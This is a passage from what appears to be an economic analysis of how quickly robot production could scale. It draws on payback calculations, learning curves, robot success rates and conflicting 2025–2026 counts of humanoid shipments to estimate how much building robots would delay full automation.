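| US synthetic rubber after the wartime shock | 4.65-fold |
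| Robots: 10,000 a year to 1 billion in five years | 10-fold |
| Robots: 200,000 a year to 1 million a month in one year | 60-fold |

The last row uses Denain and Rivière's projection for humanoids as the starting point for *AI 2027*'s robots. The scenario also includes other kinds of robot, so the true multiple could be smaller.

Nothing in the table grew tenfold a year for five years. One of the LessWrong readers estimated that output of combat aircraft grew about tenfold over one or two years early in the war, then slowed to doubling every year. Todd agreed that this was slower than his estimate requires. He argued that profit margins on the first robots could reach 90% or more, although wartime governments probably had stronger incentives and could coordinate factories better. He also guessed that superintelligent AI could make the expansion 2 to 10 times as fast as past ones, but no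 past case can test this.

### How soon a robot pays for itself

The case for very fast expansion depends on how profitable robots would be. Binder's six-week payback period is for a $30,000 robot that runs around the clock and replaces labour costing $30 an hour.

MacAskill and Moorhouse start from a more expensive robot, at $100,000. It does a job that pays $50,000 a year but works five times an employee's hours, so it does $250,000 of work a year. After $25,000 for electricity, computing, repairs and wear, the owner has $225,000 a year and recovers the price in a little over five months.

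Both calculations assume that the robot works at a person's speed for nearly every hour of the year. Real machines wait for materials, recharge and break down. The table reworks the $30,000 case with a robot that is half as fast as a person and stands idle half the time:

| Assumptions | Value of work per year | Running costs per year | Payback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human speed, every hour | $262,800 | none | 6 weeks |
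| Half speed, every hour | $131,400 | none | 12 weeks |
| Half speed, idle half the time | $65,700 | none | 24 weeks |
| The same, with maintenance at a third of the price | $65,700 | $10,000 | 28 weeks |
| The same, with heavy maintenance instead | $65,700 | $39,600 | 14 months |
| Maintenance at a third of the price, plus AI at $10 an hour | $65,700 | $53,800 | 2.5 years |

The lower maintenance rate, a third of the robot's price per year, comes from Todd. The higher rate comes from a reader in the discussion of *How quickly could robots scale up*, who noted that a car running 20 hours a day would cover about a million miles in three years. The reader estimated that a robot used this heavily could need maintenance worth 220% of its price each year. The table reduces this rate in proportion to a 12-hour day. Electricity, at about 3 cents an hour, makes no visible difference.

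The $10 an hour for AI is Todd's estimate of what the robot's software would cost to run at first. He expects better algorithms to cut this cost by two-thirds every year, so after two years it would be about $1 an hour and the payback time would fall back to roughly 31 weeks. Repairs could stay expensive for longer, because sensors and motors improve more slowly than software.

A payback time of seven months, or even 14, would still attract many investors. But the payback time depends heavily on the wage and the robot's price. At a wage of $5 an hour, which is closer to pay in many poorer countries, the slower robot would earn less than $1,000 a year after ordinary maintenance. At the American wage but a price of $100,000, it would take about three years to pay for itself, which is as long as Todd expects a robot to last.

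Humanoids cost about $100,000 when Todd wrote, though the Chinese firm Unitree already sells a child-sized one for around $13,500. He expects prices to fall by 20% with each doubling of production, as solar panel prices have. At that rate, a humanoid would cost $30,000 once makers produce about 420,000 a year, close to the most that today's supply of reducers allows. A thousandfold increase in production would cut the price from $100,000 to about $10,000. Todd thinks it could eventually fall to $2,000, because a humanoid contains only about a tenth of a car's materials. That estimate again uses weight as a measure of manufacturing effort.

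The slower robot does about 2,200 hours' worth of human work a year, so it replaces roughly one full-time employee instead of four. Factories would have to build four times as many robots to replace the same workforce.

### From profit to production

If a robot pays for itself in six weeks, its owner can then afford a second one at the current price, if somebody has one to sell. The payback time is therefore not the time it takes for the number of robots to double. MacAskill and Moorhouse make the related point that returns this high would attract a lot of outside investment, and growth would at first depend only on how fast manufacturers could build.

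The extra money would first raise prices. Even at $300,000, ten times Binder's figure, a robot that worked at full speed around the clock would pay for itself in 60 weeks, so buyers would pay that much if they had to. Humanoid makers could then outbid the makers of industrial arms for reducers, so the same number of these gears would go into more humanoids and fewer arms.

Binder expects this kind of scramble across the economy. Investors would outbid other customers for machinery and construction workers, making physical goods more expensive for a while. Higher prices would bring idle factories back into use, and more people might take factory jobs. This would raise output somewhat before any new plant is finished, but not very far, because the machine tools that make robot parts are also in short supply.

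After that, making more reducers requires more factories. The owners have to order precision machines, install them, test them until the gears are accurate enough, and teach people to run them. When profits are high, owners start sooner, build several plants at once and pay for night shifts. This shortens the process, but the steps still have to happen in order.

Buyers may also hold back even when a machine works. Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* describes a robot company that grew a great deal in six years without its machines appearing everywhere. The company seems to have needed more engineering to make its robots reliable and easy to repair, and people to maintain them, which kept its margins thin. The article makes a similar point about Waymo, whose self-driving cars basically work but will need years to replace most taxi drivers. Both firms had much weaker incentives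 than a maker of robots with a six-week payback would have, so they are better evidence about the slower robots in the table, whose profits depend on how often somebody has to fix them.

### Workers directed by AI

Denain and Rivière assume that people plan and manage the expansion. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar ask what happens if AI does this instead. They describe three stages: the AI-directed manual work mentioned earlier, then robot factories that can copy themselves, and then nanotechnology.

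*AI 2027* imagines AI systems instructing the workers through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold, and Forethought's summary gives the time as a few years. The estimate combines several gains:

- The best manual workers are perhaps two to six times as productive as the average, and AI instruction could bring most people close to the best.
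- People who lose office jobs could move into manual ones, which might double the manual workforce.
- Badly run firms could catch up with well-run ones.

The first two gains alone multiply to between 4 and 12.

The estimate that the workforce would double is probably too high. Dingel and Neiman classified 63% of American jobs as impossible to do from home. If everyone in the other 37% moved into those jobs, the number of people doing them would grow by a factor of 1.6. In Mexico, where fewer than a quarter of jobs can be done from home, it would grow by a third at most. One reader of Davidson and Hadshar's post also doubted that many office workers would choose manual work over unemployment benefits, though farm workers might move to factories for higher pay.

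Experts disagree about how much more productive excellent workers are than average ones. David Manheim objected that Davidson and Hadshar assume a bell curve, whereas a few workers may be many times better than the rest, which would make the possible gain larger. Todd replied that studies of output mostly find bell curves, except in elite knowledge work. Either way, part of the gap must come from strength, practice and better tools, which an earpiece cannot provide. More productive workers also use more steel, parts and machine time, so output would rise less than tenfold until suppliers caught up.

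Even a smaller gain would help robot production, because the gain doesn't require new robots. If AI direction let existing crews fit out factories twice as fast, the first plants would open months earlier. Denain and Rivière's estimates don't include this effect.

### Factories that copy themselves

In the second stage, robots do all the physical work, including making more robots and the factories that build them. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that, with current physical technology and abundant AI labour, the stock could double in about a year. They used a couple of rough approaches and intend the figure as an order of magnitude, closer to a year than to a month or a decade.

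In another Forethought paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate how quickly automated factories and robots could double in number. They suppose that automated factories can produce an equal number of new ones in two years, because new power plants and advanced factories take one to three years to build. If 75% of the factories work on this and the rest make other goods, the total grows by 75% every two years and doubles in about two and a half. For robots, they use the payback time of the $100,000 robot. If its owners spend everything it earns on more robots, the stock doubles in about six months.

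The slower calculation is better evidence about production because it starts from how long factories take to build. The six-month figure measures income and assumes that the price of a robot stays at $100,000 however much demand grows. A year therefore looks optimistic for the first doublings. However, Binder's input-output calculation, which does include suppliers, also gives about a year once the economy has the right mix of industries.

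Like Binder's growth rate, the one-year figure applies only once robots can do all the work, and it is not an estimate of when that will happen.

### Learning curves

Manufacturers usually get better at making a product as they make more of it. A learning curve describes this as a fixed percentage fall in cost for every doubling of production. With a fall of 20%, as in solar panels, the cost halves after about three doublings.

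Davidson and Hadshar use learning curves to estimate how much robot production would speed up. They reason that if the cost of making a robot halves, the same economy can make twice as many, and the growth rate doubles. There is no reliable learning curve for robots, so they collected figures for other industries. Computer and other hardware industries needed 1 to 2.5 doublings of production to halve their costs, energy industries 2 to 10, and the economy as a whole about 3. They conclude that the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate doubled.

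This assumption matters a lot over many doublings. Suppose the first takes a year and the stock grows a thousandfold, which is ten doublings:

| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Time to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|
| Costs never fall | 10 years |
| 5 | 5.8 years |
| 3 | 4.4 years |
| 1 | 2.0 years |

Davidson and Hadshar also list a figure of 0.2 doublings for Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip, but treat it as an outlier. A reader could not find that figure in the source and suggested about two doublings instead, based on chip costs falling by 20–30% with each doubling.

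However, cheaper robots raise growth less if factories still take as long to build. Using the previous section's formula for construction lags with a constant lag of six months, halving the cost of capital raises a growth rate of 0.69 a year (one doubling per year) to about 1.12. Without the lag, it would rise to 1.39.

Solar power shows that prices can fall without growth speeding up to match. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, solar panels cost less than a two-hundredth of their 1976 price, yet capacity has grown by an average of only about 27% a year. The comparison is imperfect because solar panels do not build more solar panels and their makers had to find customers, whereas each robot in a robot economy adds to production. But robots would still need sites, power connections and materials, and a lower price per robot would not provide these.

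### Smaller and faster machines

Davidson and Hadshar's third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things. Smaller objects are generally quicker to make, and small organisms reproduce faster than large ones. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days. From these examples, they suggest that machines able to rebuild a whole economy might eventually double in days or weeks. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, also discuss the case for weekly doublings.

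Fruit flies show that physics permits a moving, sensing thing to copy itself that fast. Some readers of *The Industrial Explosion* argued that superintelligent designers could beat evolution, and others that such designers would skip large robots and go straight to nanotechnology. But a fruit fly grows on rotting fruit, which already contains most of the complex molecules it needs, and it makes only more flies. A robot needs refined metals, magnets and chips, and the machines that make those are large, slow to build and made mostly from parts that other machines produce. Designs that avoid these requirements may be possible, but nobody yet knows how long they would take to invent.

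## What robots can do and how many are in use

The production estimates above assume that robots are worth making by the million, which depends on whether they can do the work. Binder thinks robots will be able to do it once AI can do all desk work, because such an AI could also control machines. If he is right, full automation needs no separate breakthrough in robotics, and the main delay is the time it takes to build things.

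### From desk work to robot control

Binder's main evidence is that people already do skilled work with remote-controlled machines. Binder writes that operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and that they later built underwater structures and performed surgery from a distance. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century. Amputees have even farmed and welded with split hooks, which are just two rigid fingers worked by a cable. A person controls the machine in all the remote-controlled cases, so Binder concludes that control is what robots lack.

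This argument is almost true by definition. Steering a machine through a screen and a joystick is a cognitive task, so an AI that could do every job people do through a computer could also do the remote operator's job. But few people do that job, and an AI could master accounting, law and programming and still be unable to braze a pipe by remote control. Someone who forecasts AI for "all cognitive tasks" from its progress in mathematics and coding may be leaving out the skills needed to control robots.

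Binder replies that ordinary remote work, such as mechanical engineering and animation, already requires spatial reasoning, physical prediction and real-time control. These jobs are poor examples of real-time control. An animator can spend a day on a few seconds of movement, whereas a robot pouring coffee has to stop when the cup is full. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a test of this skill, in which a robot-reasoning model from July 2026 had to find the right moment to act or switch tasks. It was 91.3% accurate, with an average timing error of 0.96 seconds, which could be long enough to overfill the cup.

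### Moravec's paradox and the shortage of examples

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that computers could match adults at intelligence tests or draughts far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He attributed this to evolution, because animals have been perceiving and moving for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. In his view, the skills that feel effortless to people therefore depend on the most elaborate parts of the brain. A robotics lead quoted in Google's *How we built the new family of Gemini Robotics models* made a similar observation: "What comes naturally to humans is difficult for robots."

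The paradox describes what engineers have found hard so far and doesn't imply that machines can never do these things. In 1988 engineers mostly had to write rules, and nobody can write down exactly how to tie a shoelace. Robots now learn from examples, but examples are scarce. Language models learned from text already on the internet. No comparable record exists of how hands move and how hard they press, so robot makers have to create one. The usual method, an interviewee explains in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, is to have a person perform the task hundreds of times by remote control and then train a model on the recordings.

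The shortage may be less severe than it sounds. The interviewee had designed tasks, such as turning a key and spreading peanut butter, to be too hard for robots that rely on cameras and simple grippers. He expected the tasks to require a sense of force, but the company Physical Intelligence managed them with cameras alone, and he admits he "wildly underestimated" what was possible. For most of the tasks, the company needed less than nine hours of new recordings, according to *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review of robot abilities by the Epoch AI researchers who also estimated robot production. However, the robots succeeded only about 52% of the time. With the key, the robot took about five times as long as a person, and there was no evidence that it could open other locks.

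Rivière and Denain call this ability to cope with new objects and places "transfer", and consider the lack of it the main bottleneck. Training on many tasks seems to help. The Toyota Research Institute ran 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation, and found that a model trained on many tasks and then adjusted to one did at least as well as a model trained only on that task in nearly all cases. A model that Physical Intelligence trained on data from about 104 homes could tidy bedrooms in other homes, though often not at the first attempt.

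General-purpose language models offer a more direct test of Binder's claim, because they learned mainly from the material of desk work. In late 2025 the firm Andon Labs put six of them in charge of a small wheeled robot. DIGITIMES reported that the firm's co-founder concluded such models "are not ready to be robots". The models sometimes misjudged terrain, failed to recognise that the robot had wheels, or caused it to fall down stairs. The AI company Anthropic found that newer models are substantially better at adjusting their strategy and at turning images into suitable actions.

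In Anthropic's tests, language models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints themselves, but they completed real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a controller that engineers had already trained to move the robot. So the models supply the planning, while the skill of movement, which Moravec thought hardest for machines, still comes from a separate system trained on physical data.

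Binder could still be right about more advanced AI. Most of a robotics engineer's work is cognitive, including designing simulators, writing training code and working out why a gripper slipped. An AI that could do all desk work could do this too, and might solve the control problem, which today's models do not solve. It would still have to test its controllers on real machines, which takes time and hardware. The premise therefore seems more plausible as a claim about what AI would eventually achieve than about what it could do at first.

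### How often robots fail

The most encouraging factory result comes from the Chinese battery maker CATL. Rivière and Denain report that the company has deployed humanoid robots to insert connectors into battery packs, and that it claims they work at human speed with 99% reliability. The connectors hang on flexible cables, which robots usually handle badly. But the figure is the company's own and covers a single job, and 99% reliability would still mean about one failure in every 100 insertions.

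A robot that attempts one task a minute makes 480 attempts in an eight-hour shift. The table shows how many would fail at various reported success rates:

| Robot and task | Success rate | Failures per 480 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Physical Intelligence, the key and similar challenges | about 52% | 230 |
| Figure's humanoid, handling parcels in a one-hour demonstration | 95% | 24 |
| CATL's humanoids, inserting battery connectors | 99% | 5 |
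| DYNA Robotics, folding napkins for 24 hours | 99.4% | 3 |
| Commercial warehouse robots, handling goods | 99% to 99.9% | 0.5 to 5 |

Some failures are easier to recover from than others. A robot that drops a parcel can often pick it up again, as Figure's robot did, but a dropped windscreen is ruined. If a robot with a 95% success rate needed a person after every failure, somebody would have to step in every 20 minutes, and one worker would struggle to look after many robots.

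Failures also accumulate over long jobs. If installing a heat pump took 100 steps and a robot succeeded at each with 95% probability, it would finish fewer than 1% of installations without a mistake. At 99% per step it would finish 37%, and at 99.9% about 90%. (This treats failures as independent and ignores the robot's chances of noticing and correcting them, so it is probably too harsh.)

The type of hand makes a large difference. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives results for Gemini Robotics 2, a family of robot-control models that Google DeepMind released in July 2026. A humanoid with five-fingered hands succeeded in 92% of attempts at unscrewing a light bulb, but only 36% at screwing one in, 44% at tying a bin bag and 32% at using a dustpan. A two-armed robot with simple grippers did better on other tasks, succeeding in 74% of attempts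 at picking up and placing general objects and 90% at precise insertion. These results fit Binder's view that simple hands can do a lot, provided that firms can redesign the work around them. Such redesign is harder in a home than in a parcel depot.

Robots that mainly move around are much further along than robots that handle objects. Rivière and Denain explain that a robot crossing a room can be ten centimetres off course without trouble, but one reaching for a glass cannot. Mining companies run thousands of driverless trucks. A $29,000 drone can inspect the inside of a boiler, and machines already do some of the inspection work that used to require people to enter awkward spaces.

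Rivière and Denain graded robots' progress on 14 tasks in February 2026. Only two had reached full commercial use: picking goods of varying weight and fragility, and underwater navigation. Two more, food delivery and carrying people around buildings, were in pilot use. Robots had shown most of the necessary skills in the laboratory for another three: sorting parcels, folding laundry and tidying a bedroom. The other seven, including fitting cables inside a computer, assembling furniture, cooking and cleaning a kitchen, were further behind. Rivière and Denain graded the cable task low despite CATL's result, because a computer case is cramped and hard to see into.

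### Speed and time without help

Rivière and Denain found that robots typically take 3 to 10 times as long as people to do a task. They argue that this matters less than reliability, because a robot can work 20 hours a day. But at these speeds, a robot would replace fewer workers than Binder's estimate of about four. Twenty hours a day is 7,300 hours a year. At a third of human speed, the robot does about 2,430 hours' worth of human work, or 1.2 full-time jobs of 2,000 hours each. At a tenth of human speed, it does little more than a third of one job. Replacing the same workforce would then take roughly 4 to 12 times as many robots as Binder assumes.

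In commercial warehouses, Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm that stows and picks goods, works at close to human speed and calls a person when it cannot handle an item. Boston Dynamics' Stretch appears to unload boxes from containers faster than people do, but an employee has to bring it to the container, and it costs an estimated $300,000 to $500,000. The claim that such robots are at least 99% reliable comes from interviews with roboticists, not from published failure logs.

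The best published evidence that robots can work unsupervised for long periods comes from DYNA, whose robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human intervention, at a reported 60% of human speed. The robot took about 100 seconds per napkin, which implies that a person takes about a minute. That seems slow unless the folds were elaborate, so the 60% figure may overstate the robot's relative speed. In commercial use, DYNA's system folded over 200,000 towels in three months for ten clients; 99% were acceptable, and a laundry can refold the rest.

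Robots that have been in use for months may still need human help. Loki Robotics says its cleaning robots worked eight-hour shifts in offices and on campuses for more than six months, but people had to take over by remote control in many unusual situations. The robots were also about ten times slower than a person at carrying a bin bag out of a building.

### Five million robots, mostly without eyes

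Factories had a record 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body. Factories installed more than 600,000 robots during the year, but the stock grew by only about 410,000, so roughly 190,000 of the new robots replaced old ones. At 9% a year, the stock doubles every eight years.

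China installed 354,000 of these robots, 59% of the total, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). That was about 59,000 more than in 2024, which accounts for nearly all of the worldwide increase. The IFR expects the Chinese market to grow by 5 to 10% a year until 2029, so it does not foresee the boom that would follow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work.

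Under the definition IFR (2026) uses, an industrial robot is a reprogrammable machine that can manipulate things and move along at least three axes. It doesn't have to see or decide anything. Most of the 5 million robots repeat fixed movements, such as welding the same joint on every car. They show how much physical work machines can do when engineers arrange everything around them, but they are weak evidence of what machines can do in a place that changes every day.

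The world's factories have 152 industrial robots for every 10,000 employees, or one for every 66. South Korea has the highest ratio, with one for about every nine. Even there, manufacturers have far more employees than robots, though they might have employed more people without the robots.

The IFR keeps a separate count of robots that work outside manufacturing. Suppliers shipped almost 250,000 such robots for professional use in 2025, 24% more than the year before. About 117,000 of them were for transport and logistics, where a robot can be useful without dexterous hands.

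### Counting humanoids

The market for humanoid robots is much smaller, and its exact size is unknown. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted just over 22,000 shipments worldwide in the first half of 2026. In the same week, the head of a Chinese industry group said that China alone had shipped more than 40,000 in those six months (廖, 2026, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*).

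Some other counts are higher than Counterpoint's, and some are lower. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives figures from the research firm Smart Analytics Global and from an alliance of Chinese humanoid companies. CGTN (2026) reports the market research firm IDC's count for 2025, and Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) reports the firm's count for 2026. The alliance's figure for 2025 appears on the website CNMRA.

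| Who counted | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global, worldwide | not given | 19,100 |
| Counterpoint Research, worldwide | 16,000 | over 22,000 |
| IDC, worldwide | 18,000 | nearly 25,000 |
| Chinese alliance, Chinese makers only | 20,000 | over 30,000 |
| Chinese industry group, China only | not given | over 40,000 |

AgiBot and Unitree account for about 2,400 of the roughly 3,000 robots separating the two lowest counts. Counterpoint credits AgiBot with 9,700 robots and Unitree with more than 7,000. The lower count, as given in TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026), has 8,400 and 5,900.

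Firms can also count a robot when they build it, ship it or sell it. According to its listing prospectus, Unitree built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and booked sales of 5,215. The market research firm Omdia had put its shipments at 4,200, according to TechNode (2026). These differences are too small to explain why one total is nearly twice another.

Differences in coverage could explain more of the gap. The alliance's 2025 total includes many small makers, and trackers may disagree about whether to count child-sized robots or robots with a human-like upper body on wheels. Only 1,300 of the 5,200 humanoids that IDC attributed to AgiBot in 2025 were full-size. Even so, the figure of 40,000 is hard to reconcile with the others. If AgiBot and Unitree shipped about 17,000 between them, all other Chinese makers together must have shipped at least 23,000, yet the third-largest maker in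 Counterpoint's data shipped about 1,100. The alliance did not disclose its method, so Counterpoint's and IDC's figures are safer to use, though they are not audited either. Modern Robotics' *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (2026) warns that many estimates rest on the companies' own numbers.

Shipments kept growing in the third quarter. Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 humanoid robots shipped from July to September, bringing the year's total to more than 38,000, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* (2026). If the fourth quarter only matches the third, shipments for 2026 will total about 54,000, or 3.4 times Counterpoint's figure for 2025. That is close to doubling every six months, the rate Denain and Rivière used as the starting point for their production forecast.

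### What buyers do with them

Most of these robots are used outside factories and warehouses. According to Counterpoint, more than 60% went to entertainment, research and producing training data in the first half of 2026, about 19% to services such as guiding visitors, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to logistics. In an earlier analysis, IDC (2026) put more than 85% of deployments in performances, education, data collection and guided tours.

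This seems to conflict with TechNode's report that over 70% of shipments were for "industrial and commercial applications", up from about 50% a year earlier. The difference may be that "commercial" includes firms that rent out dancing robots and shops with a robot at the door.

Li (2026) writes in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1* that mass production of humanoid robots exceeds proven demand, and that the next test is whether the robots can work reliably and cheaply enough to justify the scale of production. Some demand comes from governments. Chen (2026), in *Consumer market may drive humanoid robot volumes*, reports that public-sector data collection projects keep increasing. Each robot in these projects needs a human operator, so for now it creates work. It may still bring automation closer, because its recordings help relieve the shortage of training data.

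Prices also suggest that factory robots are a different product from most robots in the totals. IDC's 2025 figures of $440 million for 18,000 robots imply an average price of about $24,000. UBTECH, which sells mainly to manufacturers, sold 1,079 full-size humanoids that year for about 820 million yuan, or around $114,000 each, including services. A forecast that combines total shipments with the average price would therefore overstate how many affordable factory robots the industry is making.

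The uses of humanoid robots are changing, though not yet mainly towards factory work. HumanoidMegaHub attributes most of the third quarter's growth to theme parks, shops and other public venues. In October, Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) showed an AgiBot robot performing a tea ceremony at a theme park. Counterpoint expects services and industry to overtake shows and research as the main source of growth over the next five years. Several manufacturers are running trials, and the farm-equipment maker AGCO plans to put Agility's humanoids on a factory floor in Kansas in 2027.

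### From shipments to jobs

Shipments are good evidence about supply. They show that manufacturers can already make tens of thousands of humanoids a year and are expanding fast. To work out how much labour the robots replace, one would also need to know how many are in regular use, how long and how fast they work, and how many people look after them:

jobs replaced = robots in use × hours per year × speed relative to a person ÷ 2,000 − people tending them

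Counterpoint's figures imply that about 4,000 of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to manufacturing and logistics. If they all worked 20 hours a day at a tenth to a third of human speed, they would do the work of roughly 1,400 to 4,800 people, without subtracting the people who tend them. The true number is probably lower, since many of these robots are in trials. By comparison, the American heating and cooling trade employs about 410,000 people.

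The 600,000 industrial robots installed in 2025 probably affected far more jobs, but the formula does not work well for them. A welding arm may be much faster than a person at one movement but useless for anything else, and about a third of the new robots only replaced old ones.

Employment figures from individual firms can also be misleading. HumanoidMegaHub reports that the Japanese retailer Aeon opened a logistics hub with more than 90 robots in October 2026 and cut 39 workers there. Aeon's total workforce grew by more than 11,000 in the same year. The robots may well have replaced labour at the hub, but neither the company's total headcount nor the number of robots it bought would show this.

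## How much later full automation comes when physical work is counted

A few thousand humanoid robots now work in factories and warehouses, and the world would need hundreds of millions for machines to do all physical work. Building them could delay the point when machines actually do all tasks by about a decade, and the point when robots accelerate output growth by a little less. It would hardly affect when AI can do all cognitive tasks. It would also have little effect on when machines can do all tasks, because a few working robots would be enough to show that they can.

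### When machines can do the work

In GATE, the share of tasks that AI can do depends only on effective compute. Adding a limit on robots to the model would reduce how much brazing gets done, but AI would still become able to braze at the same level of compute. A shortage of robots therefore has no direct effect on the date when AI can do every task.

Physical limits indirectly affect when full automation arrives, because output pays for AI. A model that lets AI do physical work without robots overstates output, which gives the planner too much to spend on chips and research.

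Suppose AI has learned 80% of all tasks, including every cognitive one. With unlimited digital workers, displaced workers who move freely and a fixed capital stock, output in GATE would be about 14 times its starting level. Without robots, AI could do only the cognitive tasks, which account for about 46% of wages if Dingel and Neiman's work-from-home jobs are used as a proxy. Output would then be about 2.8 times its starting level. If the same share of output is spent on AI in both cases, GATE overstates that spending by a factor of five. Computing capacity that doubles every ten months takes about two years to grow fivefold, so GATE's date for full automation would be about two years too early.

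The error is smaller at earlier stages. When AI has learned half of the cognitive tasks and half of the physical ones, the same calculation overstates output about twofold, a difference of ten months. Better algorithms also raise effective compute, so the shortfall might take less time to make up, although research would also slow if it got less money.

The harder physical work is for AI to learn, the later full automation comes. Each tenfold increase in the computing that physical work requires adds almost three years if computing keeps doubling every ten months. In the worked example in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, where this requirement is ten million times higher, workers still earn about half of all income in the decades after cognitive work is automated but before physical work is. Robots also need practice with real objects, which GATE leaves out, but this takes far fewer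 robots than doing the world's work would.

Past progress in robotics suggests that full automation of physical work is a long way off. According to Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), the amount of physical work still beyond robots has shrunk by about 2% a year. At that rate, the remaining work halves every 34 years. Robots can now do three quarters of US physical tasks, but mostly in limited settings, and they can do little nursing or general repair work even in highly controlled settings. For most of the period behind this estimate, engineers had to program every movement, so the trend may be a poor guide to robots that learn.

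### Building half a billion robots

Suppose machines become able to do every physical task. The workforce in GATE is 3.6 billion people. If the share of jobs that cannot be done from home were the same everywhere as in the United States, about 2.3 billion people would have such jobs. Some of those jobs are not mainly physical, so two billion is a reasonable rough figure for the number of workers robots would have to replace. If one robot replaces four people, as Binder estimates, that would take 500 million robots.

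Manufacturers are on course to ship roughly 50,000 humanoids in 2026. If yearly output starts there and doubles every T years, it grows at a continuous rate g = 0.693/T, and the total reaches 500 million after

t = (1/g) × ln(1 + 10,000g) years

The 10,000 is the number of years the job would take at today's output.

If output doubles every six months, as humanoid robot output recently has, the formula gives about 7 years. If it doubles every ten months, as quadruped output has, the formula gives 11 years, and at 16 months it gives 16. Denain and Rivière use 16 months as the slow end of their range for established types of robot after a surge in demand. At 27% growth a year, the average for solar capacity since 1976, the formula gives about 33 years.

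Most of the robots arrive near the end. In the ten-month case, factories build half of them in the last ten months, by which time they are making 420 million a year, more than four times the world's output of cars. That is probably more than anyone would build factories for. If a robot lasts three years, as Todd expects, keeping 500 million in service takes only about 170 million new ones a year. If output stopped growing at that level, the stock would reach 500 million about two years later than the formula says. (A fast-growing economy might want many more robots, in which case the expansion would continue.)

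The starting point matters as well as the doubling time. The table gives the number of years from the day machines can do all physical work until there are enough of them:

| Yearly output on that day | Doubling every 6 months | Every 10 months | Every 16 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 6.9 | 10.9 | 16.5 |
| 50,000, but each robot replaces only one person | 7.9 | 12.5 | 19.1 |
| 1 million | 4.7 | 7.3 | 10.7 |
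| 10 million | 3.1 | 4.5 | 6.3 |
| 40 million (half the world's car plants converted) | 2.1 | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Overestimating what each robot can do has a fairly small effect on the estimated date of full automation. If a robot replaces one person instead of four, the world needs four times as many robots, which takes only two more doublings of the robot stock.

Starting from production of 1 million robots a year instead of 50,000 shortens the wait more, by two to six years. Manufacturers will probably have expanded by the time machines can do the last tasks, because robots that can do some jobs will sell before robots that can do every job. Denain and Rivière think reducer makers' current plans would support 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by 2030, even without a surge in demand. But there is a limit to how far ahead anyone will build, because a robot bought three years before it becomes useful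 may be worn out by then.

Other kinds of robot could provide part of the head start. Makers produced about 570,000 robotic arms in 2025. If AI-controlled arms could replace as many people as humanoids do, adding that production to the starting point would shorten the ten-month case by about three years.

Converting car plants to build humanoid robots would shorten the wait most. The table leaves out the 6 to 10 months it takes to retool an American assembly plant. Making 40 million humanoids a year would also require 80 times today's supply of the scarcest type of reducer, so the converted plants would stand partly idle until gear makers caught up.

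### Whether buyers would want them

These calculations assume that buyers want every robot they can get, which is far from true today. Anthropic estimates that robots are cost-competitive with people for 0.3% of US job tasks. If robot prices keep falling as they have, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. On this trend, low demand would hold back automation long after factories could supply the robots.

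Prices could fall faster than that. Denain and Rivière report that Chinese makers sell four-legged robots for less than a tenth of what the American firm Boston Dynamics charges, and that the cheapest costs about $1,600. A robot that could do any physical job would also be worth much more to its owner than today's robots are. So the 40-year figure is better evidence about robots like today's than about those in the 500 million calculation.

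The roboticist Rodney Brooks writes that home electrification, air travel and container shipping each took more than 50 years of continuous large-scale deployment to reshape the economy. Binder expects human-level AI to spread more like skilled workers arriving in an economy than like cars or trains, and he notes that people took up generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet. Binder's comparison works well for software, which a firm can start using the same day. Brooks's examples are closer to robots, which a firm has to buy, find room for and maintain. Unlike the technologies Brooks lists, however, robots could help build more of themselves.

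### Growth before the last job is gone

Output can grow rapidly well before robots replace all workers. A small increase in any input raises output in proportion to that input's share of income. Labour receives 65% of income in GATE, and jobs that people cannot do from home account for 54% of US wages, so 1% more physical work raises output by about 0.35%.

If there are 50 million robots, a tenth of the eventual number, and the stock doubles every ten months, they add physical work at a yearly rate of about 8% of what people do today, which adds about three percentage points to economic growth. This doubles the world economy's usual growth rate almost three years before the robots could replace all two billion workers. With the other doubling times, growth doubles between 2 and 3.5 years before that point. This assumes that displaced workers find other useful work. If those workers stopped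 working instead, the robots would at first only replace their output.

Using the first robots to help make more machines would have a larger effect. Services hardly affect the growth rate in Binder's model, so millions of people could still work in hospitals and nurseries while industrial output doubled every year or two.

If AI first directs human workers, as Davidson and MacAskill describe, output growth could also accelerate soon after AI masters cognitive work, before there are many robots. The number and strength of those workers would limit the acceleration.

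### What surveys of experts can and cannot show

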